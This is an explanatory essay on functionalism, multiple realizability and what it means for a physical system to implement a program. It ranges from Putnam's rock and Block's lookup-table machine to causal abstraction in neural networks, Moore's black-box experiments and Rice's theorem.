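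An AND gate can be a circuit with two switches and an electromagnet. When both switches are closed, current flows and the magnet pulls a third switch shut. How the magnet attracts metal is a question for physics, so the analysis stops there. Block calls a part at this lowest level a primitive processor. Any two primitive processors that give the same outputs for the same inputs are computationally equivalent, however they work. Larger parts can give the same outputs for the same inputs and still perform different computations, as the two multiplication programs do.

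### Square pegs and sundials

Block also describes an AND gate made from a cat and three mice. The cat strains at its leash hard enough to open the third mouse's gate only when it sees both other mice. An adder made of such gates would follow the same program as an electrical one, but an explanation in terms of electromagnets would leave out what the two adders have in common.

In *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that physical detail can make an explanation worse. He imagined a board with a one-inch square hole and a round hole one inch in diameter, and a cubical peg slightly less than an inch wide. The peg fits through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, a physicist could deduce this by calculating every possible path of the peg's particles. Putnam thought this was a terrible explanation, if it was one at all, because it obscured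 the relevant facts, which are that the peg and board are rigid and that each face of the peg measures about 1.3 inches from corner to corner, too wide for the round hole. An explanation based on those facts also works for pegs made of other rigid materials.

Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) extended the argument to scientific laws. One of his examples was Gresham's law in economics, that bad money drives out good. People can pay with banknotes, cheques or strings of shells, so a physical description of every payment would be a long list of things that don't form a category in physics. Economics can therefore have a law with no counterpart in physics, even though every payment is a physical event. Fodor thought the same was true of psychology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* describes his position as a middle way between behaviourism and dualism (the view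 that minds are made of something non-physical).

Dennett (1981), in *Brainstorms*, similarly pointed out that a sundial, a grandfather clock and a digital watch can all show ten o'clock without having in common any physical feature that makes this so. He then used the argument against functionalists who expected everyone who believes that snow is white to be in the same state of the same program. Given how much people differ in nature and upbringing, he saw no more reason to expect them to share a program than to share a brain chemistry. He proposed that people with the same belief are alike in that we can predict their behaviour by ascribing the belief to them.

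Putnam's example shows that a less detailed explanation can be better, though the material still matters to some extent, since a peg made of putty might squeeze through the round hole. The example does not show that anything other than a brain could have a mind.

### How different are the brains?

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale questioned the biological evidence in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999). Neuroscientists identify corresponding brain areas in different species and use studies of monkeys to work out what human brain areas do. This would make little sense if each species carried out the same mental functions in its own way. Bechtel and Mundale suspected that philosophers had been describing brains in more detail than minds. We ignore many differences in behaviour when we say that a person and an octopus are both hungry, so we should be willing to ignore many differences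 between their brains too. If we describe their brains in detail, we should describe their hunger in similar detail, and we may then find that they are not in the same state.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro added in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016) that physical differences count only if they affect how the job gets done. A red corkscrew and a blue one remove corks in the same way, so they are not two realizations of a corkscrew in any interesting sense. A corkscrew with one lever and another with a pair of arms are better candidates. Polger and Shapiro concluded that real cases of multiple realization are much rarer than functionalists had assumed. In one apparent case, surgeons redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to a part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the animals came to see with it. But the redirected signals had given that part much of the structure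 of an ordinary visual area, so it may have been doing the same job in much the same way.

Functionalists can reply with the example of the gates. Four pairs of inputs and their outputs define an AND gate exactly, so this description of its role isn't too coarse, yet a cat fills the role very differently from an electromagnet. The evidence from monkeys and ferrets also concerns related animals with similar brains, and reveals little about machines. Functionalists can add that their definition of a mental state requires only that other materials could fill the role, not that any do.

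These replies defend the definition better than they defend the method. If related animals carry out mental functions in similar ways, psychologists have good reason to study brains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers now think the identity theory, which holds that each type of mental state is a type of brain state, may apply to more creatures than functionalists assumed.

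### What the hardware can explain

Block accepts that hardware matters to investigators. He writes that only a fool would refuse to open an alien computer if asked to discover its program by any means possible.

Physical facts explain why a machine can run its program. Under Cummins's definition, a part has a function in a system only if it can perform that function, which depends on the part's physical properties. Dennett also accepted this, writing that we could not think if our brains were "as homogeneous as jelly", because not every structure can do every job.

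They also explain errors. Suppose the AND gate that carries from the rightmost column of the adder breaks and always outputs 0. The repeated-addition program now gives 133 for 13 times 11, if it uses a separate circuit to count down N. Every second round, five times in all, it adds 1 and 1 in the rightmost column and loses a carry worth 2. The shifting program still gives 143, because M always ends in 0 after the first round, so that column never produces a carry. To explain the wrong answer, we need to know both which gate broke and which program was running.

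Finally, physical facts can show which of two programs a machine is running when both give the same answers. Timing is one clue, since with 200 in N, repeated addition takes 200 rounds and shifting takes eight. A designer could hide this difference by adding delays, but the registers would still hold different values. After two rounds of 13 times 11, A holds 26 under repeated addition and 39 under shifting. To check this, the investigator first has to find out which voltages make up A.

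### Are functional analyses incomplete?

In *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience* (2011), Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued that a functional analysis is a "mechanism sketch", an incomplete description of a mechanism. A full description identifies the parts, what they do and how they are organized, while a functional analysis leaves out some of the structure. If psychologists say that a task consists of certain subtasks, they imply that something in the brain performs those subtasks, and neuroscientists may find that nothing does. Piccinini and Craver concluded that psychology cannot be independent of neuroscience.

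The multipliers support part of their argument. Each program could explain the machine's answers, and we can't tell which explanation is correct without evidence about the machine itself.

Daniel Weiskopf replied in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2011) that a psychological model can be a good explanation even if its components don't match distinct parts of the brain. A single function might be spread over many structures that also do other things. Another reply is that an explanation is incomplete only if it omits a detail that makes a difference to what is being explained. The adder's material is irrelevant to why repeated addition takes eleven rounds to multiply by 11, though it may be essential to explaining why the machine fails on hot days. Investigators can also use physical evidence to discover a program without including that evidence in the explanation, so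 needing to look inside does not by itself make every functional explanation a sketch.

### A machine with every answer stored

If two programs can give the same answers, a program that is not intelligent at all might answer as well as one that is. Block describes such a program in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to attack the view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything someone might say to it.

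Block imagines a typed conversation lasting an hour. Because people can only type so fast, the number of possible conversations is finite. A large team of programmers writes down every remark that could open a conversation and chooses one sensible reply to each, perhaps the one Block's Aunt Bertha would give. They then do the same for everything the other person might type next, and so on until the hour is up. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would talk as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance.

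One objection is that nobody could build this machine. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 sentences. Even if the machine stores only one reply to each remark and the other person contributes half the sentences, it needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block replies that his opponents were offering a definition of intelligence, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

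Block's opponents could change the definition to require that the machine avoid this explosion in size. Block answers that they would then be judging intelligence partly by what happens inside, which is his own view. He also describes a computer that avoids the explosion by calculating the movements of every particle in a person's body, and he doubts that it would be intelligent either. This example is less convincing because the simulation reproduces the brain's organization as well as its outputs, so a functionalist could reasonably call it intelligent.

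Block claims only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up stored replies, don't count as intelligence. He doesn't require machines to think as humans do. He imagines Martians who talk and act like us but process information very differently, and says that refusing to call them intelligent would be chauvinism.

Block's machine refutes the definition, but no real machine could store all the replies it would need. Anything that can hold sensible conversations on any subject must therefore produce many of its replies without looking them up. Behaviour is thus good evidence against a complete lookup table, though it doesn't show which of the many other possible programs is running.

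### Mary, Ruth and Sally

Dennett's example of Mary and the two robots involves less extreme internal differences. We could imagine that Mary and Ruth, the robot that works as she does, multiply by repeated addition, while Sally gets the same results by shifting digits. Sally may take a different amount of time and make different mistakes, but Dennett held that if Mary believes something, both robots believe it too. He did not expect ascribing beliefs to predict delays and mistakes.

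Dennett argued against Fodor's idea that beliefs are sentences in a language of thought. Most of us have long believed that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, but our brains probably didn't contain a sentence to that effect before anyone mentioned it. Dennett also recalled a programmer who said of a rival's chess program that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, since an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, but the program contained no line to that effect.

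These examples count against the view that each belief is stored as its own sentence, but they don't show that the inside is irrelevant. Stich replies with an example from Dennett, who had admitted that we would be shaken to discover that some apparent people were puppets controlled by Martians. Stich points out that we could still predict the puppets by ascribing beliefs to them, so on Dennett's definition nothing should have changed. He concludes that the ordinary idea of belief, at least the one we use when we hold people responsible, includes some assumptions about what goes on inside.

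### The boy at the lemonade stand

Stich also objects to Dennett's assumption of rationality. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, Dennett's method suggests that he misunderstands the value of the coins or wants to cheat us. Most people would first suppose he is bad at sums. A perfectly rational believer would also accept every logical consequence of its beliefs. Stich imagines an engineer named Oscar who fails to prevent an explosion. Oscar's data logically implied that there was danger, but nobody could have known this until a mathematician proved a theorem six months later. We don't blame Oscar, because we don't think he believed everything that followed from his data.

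Dennett sometimes suggested that evolution would make creatures mostly rational. Stich replies that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that gets sick once and then avoids every similar food will be wrong about most of those foods, but it may live longer.

Dennett's better answer, which Stich calls the soft line, is that we start by assuming people are rational and then correct our predictions using what we know about their weaknesses. Stich finds this much more plausible, but thinks we compare other people with ourselves rather than with a rational ideal. This would explain why we easily understand familiar mistakes but find it hard to describe the beliefs of someone very unlike us.

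The soft line is enough to predict that the boy will sometimes get his sums wrong, but predicting which wrong answer he will give usually requires knowing how he adds. If he forgets to carry, he will say that 17 and 25 make 32, and for the same reason the broken adder outputs 133 for 13 times 11. In a footnote that Stich quotes, Dennett accepted that a rigorous theory of such lapses would belong to the design stance or the physical stance.

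### Three views of the inside

Some philosophers think that how something works inside matters to whether it has a mind only through its effects on behaviour. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who held that a robot that used language as we do would understand it as much as we do, even if its mechanisms were entirely different. On this view, discovering that the robot used Block's table of stored replies would be no reason to deny that it understood language.

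Others think that a system's internal workings limit what we can say about its mind but don't fully determine it. Dennett treats this limit as mainly practical, because only some structures could produce the behaviour that makes it useful to ascribe beliefs. Block treats it as part of what intelligence means, so finding a lookup table inside the robot, unlike finding Martian machinery, would show that it was never intelligent.

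Fodor and Stich hold that a system's internal organization determines whether it has beliefs. Stich takes beliefs to be internal states that help cause behaviour, and accepts that if our brains aren't organized the way everyday psychology assumes, we have no beliefs. This position is risky, but it gives scientists something definite to look for. Like Block's view, it requires a fact about how a system is organized inside, which is in doubt if, as some philosophers argue, a physical object can count as running almost any program.

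## What makes a physical system run one program rather than another

### One gate, two functions

Implementation is the relation between a physical system and a computation that it carries out. It is hard to say what this relation requires, even for a single electronic gate. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate with two inputs and one output. The output is high, between 1.0 and 1.5 volts, when both inputs are high. Otherwise it is low, between 0.2 and 0.7 volts. To use the gate in a computer, we have to decide which voltage stands for 1:

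| Voltages in | Voltage out | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If high stands for 1, the gate computes AND, because it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If low stands for 1, it computes OR, because it gives 1 when at least one input is 1. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave much the same example around 1950.

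Suppose the gate is part of a burglar alarm. Each input is high while a door is shut, and a bell rings when the output is low. Two engineers could agree about every voltage and every ring of the bell but describe the alarm differently. One might say that it stays silent if the front door is shut and the back door is shut. The other might say that it rings if the front door is open or the back door is open.

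Some parts compute the same function whichever way we label their voltages. A NOT gate, for example, still turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 when we swap the labels. Fresco and colleagues point out that the same is true of a circuit built entirely from such parts. They add that we can choose the labels but have to measure the voltages. In their view, no fact settles whether the gate in the table computes AND or OR. So if a scientist explains an animal's behaviour by saying that some of its neurons compute AND, they need more evidence, for example about what neighbouring cells do.

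### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam, who had used the square peg to defend explanations that leave out physical detail, later argued that we have far more freedom than this. *The Multiple-Computations Theorem* quotes his 1988 claim that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". A finite automaton is a machine defined by a table of states and transitions, like Turing's wheel. An open system, such as a rock, is one exposed to outside influences like light and gravity.

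Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's proof, which goes as follows:

1. Take a machine with two states, A and B, and no inputs. A always leads to B, and B to A. Over seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
2. Take a rock and divide its history from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals.
3. Let s1 be the set of all the exact physical conditions that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s7. Outside influences keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same condition twice and the sets don't overlap.
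4. Say that the rock is in state a whenever it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in state b whenever it is in s2, s4 or s6.
5. The rock has then gone through abababa. If a stands for A and b for B, it has gone through the machine's states in the right order.

The rock's states over the same seven minutes can also be mapped to other machines. The rock runs Turing's wheel with the lever off if s1, s4 and s7 stand for position 1, s2 and s5 for position 2, and s3 and s6 for position 3.

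The proof assumes that a system implements a machine if we can map the system's physical states to the machine's states so that the transitions match. *Computation in Context* (2024) explains that this simple account is attractive because it works for many kinds of computer and requires only the familiar notion of a map that preserves structure. Most philosophers now reject it, largely because of arguments like Putnam's.

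If having a mind means running the right program, Putnam's result implies that a rock has a mind. He limited the result to programs without inputs and outputs, since a rock doesn't respond to inputs as a computer does. But he argued that anything that gives the right outputs for its inputs implements every program that would produce them. Functionalism would then reduce to behaviourism, because there would be no difference between multiplying by repeated addition and multiplying by shifting digits, or between working out a reply and looking it up in Block's table.

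### Searle's wall

The philosopher John Searle reached a similar conclusion in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that a brain runs.

Searle gave no detailed proof, and he thought that a stricter definition of computation, such as one that requires a program's states to cause one another, could probably exclude the wall. But he also objected that we define a computer by 0s and 1s, which somebody has to assign to it, whereas we define a thermostat by its physical effects. A stricter definition would not meet this objection. He compared computers to chairs. An object found in nature might have the shape of a chair, but it functions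 as a chair only if somebody uses it as one.

The gate supports part of Searle's view, since its voltages don't determine which voltage represents 1. But they rule out many functions. The gate's output is high in one case out of four, so no choice of labels can make it output 1 in two cases out of four, as an EXCLUSIVE-OR gate does.

### Events that did not happen

Chalmers objected that Putnam's mapping between the rock's states and the program's covers only what the rock happened to do. To implement a program, a system must also be one that would have followed the program in other circumstances. Chalmers did not object to the strange way Putnam grouped the rock's states, because he knew of no objective way to separate natural groupings from unnatural ones.

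The rock fails this requirement in two ways. First, its transitions are unreliable, because a passing lorry at 12:03 could have shaken it into a condition that Putnam's definitions don't cover. Putnam argued that the rock's state in one minute determined its state in the next, but his calculation also used information about outside influences during the next minute. Second, nothing in the rock corresponds to states the machine didn't enter. Suppose the machine's table includes two more states, with C leading to D and D to C. A machine that starts in A never reaches them, but they are still part of its design. Chalmers concluded that Putnam had matched the rock only to a trace, the list of states a machine goes through on one run.

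Chalmers then showed how to overcome both objections. Suppose an object contains a clock, which goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock's successive states can stand for A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and for C, D, C, D when it is at 2. The transitions are reliable, and the object would have gone from C to D if someone had set the dial to 2. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that has no inputs. Chalmers accepted this result and concluded that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because they can only go through a fixed sequence of states.

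Inputs make the task harder. In Turing's machine, position 1 leads to position 2 if the lever is off and back to position 1 if it is on. A clock moves to its second state in both cases, and that state can't stand for both positions. But an object that also records its inputs can avoid this problem, because the record "off" can stand for position 2, "on" for position 1, and "off, off" for position 3. If the object lights its lamp at the right times, it meets Chalmers's conditions for implementing the wheel.

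Chalmers found this result troubling. Suppose one machine always outputs zero, and another tests whether each input is prime and then outputs zero whatever the answer. If we add a dial and a record of inputs to the first machine, it implements the second without doing any arithmetic.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied to Chalmers by defending a weaker claim, that every open system implements the trace of a program over a limited time. This matters most to people who think running a program produces conscious experience. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from Tim Maudlin. Cutting a connection that a system isn't using changes what the system would have done, but seems unlikely to change its experience. An investigator who wants to know what a machine is doing can set this puzzle aside, because they need to know how the machine would respond to the next input, which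 a trace doesn't reveal.

### Matching the parts

Chalmers's solution was to require the parts of a physical system, as well as its whole states, to match those of the program. He defined a combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of separate values. A physical system implements it only if each value on the list belongs to a different region of the system, and only if every possible combination of values would lead to the next combination that the automaton's rules specify.

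For example, the program that multiplies 13 by 11 through repeated addition has registers M, N and A, which hold 13, 9 and 26 after two rounds and 13, 8 and 39 after three. Chalmers's definition requires a separate region for each register. It also requires that if A were changed from 26 to 30 after the second round, the next round would leave 43 in A, and that if M were changed to 20 instead, it would leave 46.

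Recording inputs in each region isn't enough to meet this requirement. The next value of A depends on M, so a region that records only its own past can't stand for the right value when somebody changes M. Each region would have to record the previous contents of all the regions. With three regions, the records would triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length.

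Chalmers conceded that an imaginary system large enough to hold such records would meet his definition, although it doesn't seem to run the program. He suggested requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but did not work out the details. He also conceded that requiring separate regions may be too strict. Ordinary computers move data in memory, so a variable can occupy different places at different times. But if we drop the requirement altogether, the other tricks work again. Researchers face the same problem in neural networks, where one unit often contributes to several variables.

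Chalmers was more confident about Searle's wall, which he thought almost certainly lacks the right connections between its parts. He agreed that observers can choose between descriptions in a weak sense, because most systems implement more than one automaton. A computer can run several programs at once, and every object implements the trivial automaton with only one state. But whether a given description applies is still objective. *Computation, implementation, cognition* (Shagrir, 2012) argues that stricter theories such as Chalmers's still allow one physical system to implement several complex automata at once. If so, we can use these theories to show that a rock isn't playing chess, but not always to tell which of two programs a computer is running.

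### Where the computing happens

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, raises a different objection, about the work needed to use a mapping. His example is a waterfall. Suppose it can start in three states, each leading to a different final state. If we number the starting states 1, 2 and 3 and their final states 3, 1 and 2, the waterfall "computes" the function that turns 1 into 3, 2 into 1 and 3 into 2. With enough states, the starting states could stand for chess positions and the final states for good moves.

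To use this waterfall to play chess, we would have to translate the position on the board into a starting state, then translate the final state back into a move. Aaronson thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any method of doing this would solve the chess problem itself, without really using the water. He conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory. He has not proved this, but the burden of proof seems to fall on anyone who thinks the waterfall helps.

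Computer scientists often compare two problems by asking whether a solution to one would help solve the other. The comparison is uninformative if the method for translating between the problems is powerful enough to solve the problem alone, so they allow the translation less computing power than the problems seem to need, for instance by restricting its memory. Aaronson proposes the same rule for claims about implementation. The claim that a waterfall plays chess would then have content only if someone can translate between the waterfall's states and chess moves using methods too weak to play chess.

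This rule also counts against Putnam's rock, since grouping its states to match a chess program requires running the program first. It does not help with the gate, because swapping 0 and 1 takes almost no computation. The theory behind the rule concerns problems that can grow without limit, such as chess on larger and larger boards, so it gives no precise answer for one small circuit. *A Perspective on Putnam's Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) has the similar practical aim of finding a way to identify the automata that a physical system "naturally" implements.

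### Causal abstraction

Chalmers's requirement that a system respond correctly to changes is easier to apply with a precise account of changes and their effects. Geiger and colleagues provide one, which they call causal abstraction. In the earlier *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use it to define when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a neural network.

The definition begins with a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a rule that gives its value, usually from the values of other variables. Running the model means applying the rules in order until every variable has a value. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value, as when an engineer holds a wire at a high voltage whatever the rest of the circuit does.

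Let L be a detailed model, such as a neural network, and H a simpler one, such as an algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if

```
τ(Run(L[i])) = Run(H[ω(i)])
```

for every intervention i that the translation covers. The symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i | an intervention on the detailed model |
| L[i] | the detailed model after that intervention |
| Run | the values of all the variables after running a model |
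| τ (tau) | the map from the detailed model's values to the simple model's values |
| ω (omega) | the map from interventions on the detailed model to interventions on the simple one |
| H[ω(i)] | the simple model after the matching intervention |

On the left side, we change the network, run it and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the change, make it in the algorithm and run the algorithm. The two results must be the same. Every state of the algorithm must also have a counterpart in the network, so a trace of a single run is not enough.

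Geiger and colleagues call one simple kind of exact transformation a constructive abstraction. It assigns each variable in the algorithm its own group of variables in the network, and a function that converts the group's values into a value for the algorithm's variable. The groups can't overlap, but some network variables can be left out.

### A network that implements three gates

Geiger and colleagues apply the definition to the small network that compares two pairs of inputs. Its algorithm is a circuit of three XNOR gates, each of which gives 1 when its two inputs match and 0 when they differ. The first gate compares inputs A1 and A2 to give B1, the second compares A3 and A4 to give B2, and the third compares B1 and B2 to give the answer, C.

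The network's inputs are x1 to x4, its first layer is h1 to h4, its second is k1 to k4 and its output is y. Written out with their weights, its rules are:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)       k1 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)
h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)       k2 = max(0, h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
h3 = max(0, x3 − x4)       k3 = max(0, h1 + h2)
h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)       k4 = max(0, h3 + h4)

y  = max(0, k1 + k2 − 0.99·k3 − 0.99·k4)
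```

The mapping matches each network input to a circuit input. B1 is 1 if h1 and h2 are equal and 0 otherwise, and B2 depends on h3 and h4 in the same way. C is 1 if y is 0, and 0 if y is greater than 0. The mapping leaves out the second layer.

To check the mapping, notice that the second layer depends only on two sums, h1 + h2 and h3 + h4. When the inputs are 0s and 1s, each sum is 0 if its pair of inputs matches and 1 if it doesn't. That leaves four cases:

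| First pair | Second pair | B1, B2 | k1, k2, k3, k4 | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| different | same | 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| same | different | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| different | different | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, C is what the third XNOR gate would give for those values of B1 and B2.

The match must also hold under interchange interventions, which set part of a system to the value it would have had with a different input. With inputs 1, 0, 0, 0, the first pair differs and the second matches, so y is 0.01 and C is 0. With inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, h1 and h2 would both be 0. If we run the network on the original inputs but hold h1 and h2 at 0, y falls to 0, so C becomes 1. The matching change in the circuit sets B1 to 1, and C becomes 1 there too.

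Geiger and colleagues restrict the mapping to values that some input can produce, which avoids a mismatch at other values. For example, no input of 0s and 1s makes h1 and h2 both equal to 1. If someone sets them both to 1 while the second pair matches, y is 0.02 and C is 0. But because h1 and h2 are equal, the mapping would make B1 equal to 1, and the circuit would give 1. Their result therefore describes the network in its normal range, but not after every kind of damage.

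Even in this range, another circuit also fits. If we let B1 and B2 be 1 when a pair differs, the first two gates become EXCLUSIVE-OR gates and the third stays the same. All the interventions still match, so, as with the gate in the alarm, we can't tell from the network whether it checks each pair for sameness or difference.

### Which mappings should count

In the hand-built network, each variable has its own group of units, but this is usually not true of networks that learn from examples. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on a similar task, in which researchers could find no groups of units that matched B1 and B2. They found a match after rotating the activations, which means replacing them with weighted sums that carry the same information. For example, they might replace the activations u and v of two units with (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. An alignment map is a function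 that re-describes a network's internal states so that we can match them to an algorithm's variables.

Some alignment maps are harder to accept than rotation, which seems harmless. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a second circuit with two internal variables, D1 and D2. D1 shows whether the first two inputs match. D2 is the final answer, which a single part computes from all four inputs. No variable shows whether the last two inputs match, but we can calculate this by comparing D1 with D2. An alignment map that replaces D2 with the result of this comparison turns the second circuit into the first.

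The interventions become awkward, however. To set B1 to 1 in the original circuit, we hold one variable at 1, but in the second circuit we have to hold D1 at 1 and replace the rule for D2 with one that compares only the last two inputs. Many people would say that a circuit that needs this much rewiring doesn't really run the original algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that the circuit implements the algorithm, because the mapping still shows how to control the circuit. But Sutter and others proved in 2025 that if we allow any alignment map, almost every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. Geiger and colleagues therefore distinguish implementation from good explanation, which they think should also help predict how a system handles new cases. Many researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, partly because later layers of a network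 can easily use linear combinations of activations. This is a reasonable working assumption, but some small trained networks store information in ways that linear maps can't capture.

### Representation and purpose

Even if we restrict alignment maps, we still have to decide which voltages or activations to treat as the same value. Oron Shagrir gives the example of a circuit with low, medium and high voltages. Its output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. If we count medium as low, the circuit computes AND. If we count medium as high, it computes OR. High stands for 1 in both cases, so the two descriptions differ in how they group the voltages, not in how they label them.

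Shagrir and others think we need to know what the states represent. Geiger and colleagues give three conditions for representation. A state must carry information about something, the system must use that information in its task, and the state must be capable of being wrong about it. Suppose x3 and x4 record the expressions on two faces. Then h3 and h4 together represent whether the expressions match, if they meet these conditions.

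The condition about error leads to a circular argument. Suppose a network sometimes gives the wrong answer because two different expressions put it in the internal state that matching ones normally produce. This is an error if the network is running the XNOR circuit imperfectly. But a more complicated algorithm would fit the network exactly, including its wrong answers, and under that algorithm nothing has gone wrong. We have to prefer the simpler algorithm before we can say that the network has misrepresented the faces, so we can't use the misrepresentation to justify that preference.

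Another candidate is the system's purpose, including its role in the wider environment if necessary, which Fresco, Artiga and Wolf appeal to in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*. They imagine a plankton with two light sensors that works like Shagrir's circuit. It drifts if both sensors are dark, swims upwards if both receive bright light, and otherwise moves sideways. The plankton computes AND if evolution favoured this behaviour because swimming upwards leads to food, but OR if evolution favoured it because moving in any light takes the plankton away from its competitors. On this account, an investigator with a perfect record of the animal's nervous system would still need to know its evolutionary history to tell which function it computes.

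The philosopher Frances Egan argues in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that a device's computational description is complete once we have specified how the device behaves at different voltages, and that facts about meaning are not needed. This works well for the burglar alarm, where the two engineers disagree only about wording. But if we define a computation by its actual voltages, as some philosophers propose, an electrical AND gate and one that runs on water no longer compute the same function, and we lose the main advantage of describing them both as AND gates.

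In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) still consider what makes two physical processes run the same method an open question. Michael Rescorla doubts that implementation can be defined. In *Computational Implementation* (2016), he treats it as a basic concept, like cause or person, that we can clarify without reducing it to anything simpler. Engineers can often work without a definition because they know which voltages their designs use for 0 and 1. People investigating an unfamiliar machine have to work out how to group its physical states and what program it runs at the same time.

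## Mathematical limits on working out what a program does

### Experiments on a closed box

Some investigators can see a machine's whole mechanism, while others can see only its inputs and outputs. The mathematician Edward F. Moore studied the second case in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines have a finite number of states, like Turing's wheel. At each step, an experimenter chooses an input and sees an output that depends on the current state.

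Moore proved that no experiment can single out one machine from all possible machines. However long the experiment continues, some other machine would have given the same outputs so far but will behave differently later. For example, a machine that has behaved like Turing's wheel for a thousand steps might contain a counter that stops the wheel for good on the next step. An experimenter who knows the maximum number of states can rule out counters that are too large. If the machine can also get from any state to any other, a long enough experiment will show how it responds to any input. The experiment still won't identify the machine's parts, because machines built from different parts can respond identically to every input.

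Such an experiment can take far too long, as Moore showed with a combination lock. MIT OpenCourseWare describes a small lock of this kind, which opens when the last four digits are 0110. It has five states:

| State | Correct digits so far | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SX | none | S0 | SX |
| S0 | 0 | S0 | S01 |
| S01 | 01 | S0 | S011 |
| S011 | 011 | S0110 | SX |
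| S0110 (open) | 0110 | S0 | S01 |

Anyone with this table can read the combination from it. Someone without it may have to try all 16 combinations, and a wrong one gives no hint about the right one. A lock with n binary digits can take up to 2ⁿ trials. With 40 digits, the lock needs only 41 states but has more than a trillion possible combinations. Overlapping the attempts saves some effort, since a string of 19 digits can contain all 16 four-digit combinations, but a string that contains every 40-digit combination still has more than a trillion digits.

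Turing had made a similar point about a real computer in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he asked whether a thousand years of observation would be enough to predict a machine's behaviour. He had written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and replied to one sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the reply to an untried number.

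Turing challenged anyone to predict the program's replies to untried inputs, but he did not prove that this was impossible. At two seconds each, a thousand years allows about 16 billion replies, while there are 10 quadrillion possible inputs. If each unit of storage held one binary digit, there were 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs. A sixteen-digit reply can carry about 53 binary digits of information, so twenty replies might have ruled out nearly all of them. But nobody could check 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs against the replies, so the main obstacle may have been the search rather than a lack of data.

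### Rice's theorem

Anyone with a listing of Turing's program could have predicted its replies by following the instructions. But Turing also warned against assuming that we see all the consequences of a fact as soon as we learn it. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem showing that there is no general method for working out certain consequences of a program's code.

Rice's theorem concerns properties of the function that a program computes, such as doubling every number. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no method for examining code can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the code itself, such as its length, which is easy to check.

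The proof relies on Turing's earlier result that no checker can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, we could write a program that takes any program's code, checks whether that program would stop when given its own code, and then does the opposite. Given its own code, our program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible.

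Now suppose that somebody has a method for telling whether any program doubles its input:

1. Take any program P and any input x. We want to know whether P stops on x.
2. Write a new program Q. Given a number n, Q first runs P on x, ignores the result, and then outputs 2n.
3. If P stops on x, Q doubles every number. If P never stops on x, Q never outputs anything.
4. The method for recognizing doubling would therefore tell us whether P stops on x. Since no method can do that for every P and x, the method for recognizing doubling can't exist.

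The same argument works for any other property that some program has and a program with no output lacks. If a program with no output has the property, we can apply the argument to its absence instead.

Rice's theorem depends on programs that might run forever with unlimited memory, so it doesn't directly apply to a finite circuit. A circuit without loops always finishes and has a limited number of possible inputs, so we could try them all. A computer with finite memory must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself if its inputs don't change. The Manchester computer would have done so within about 2 to the power 165,000 steps.

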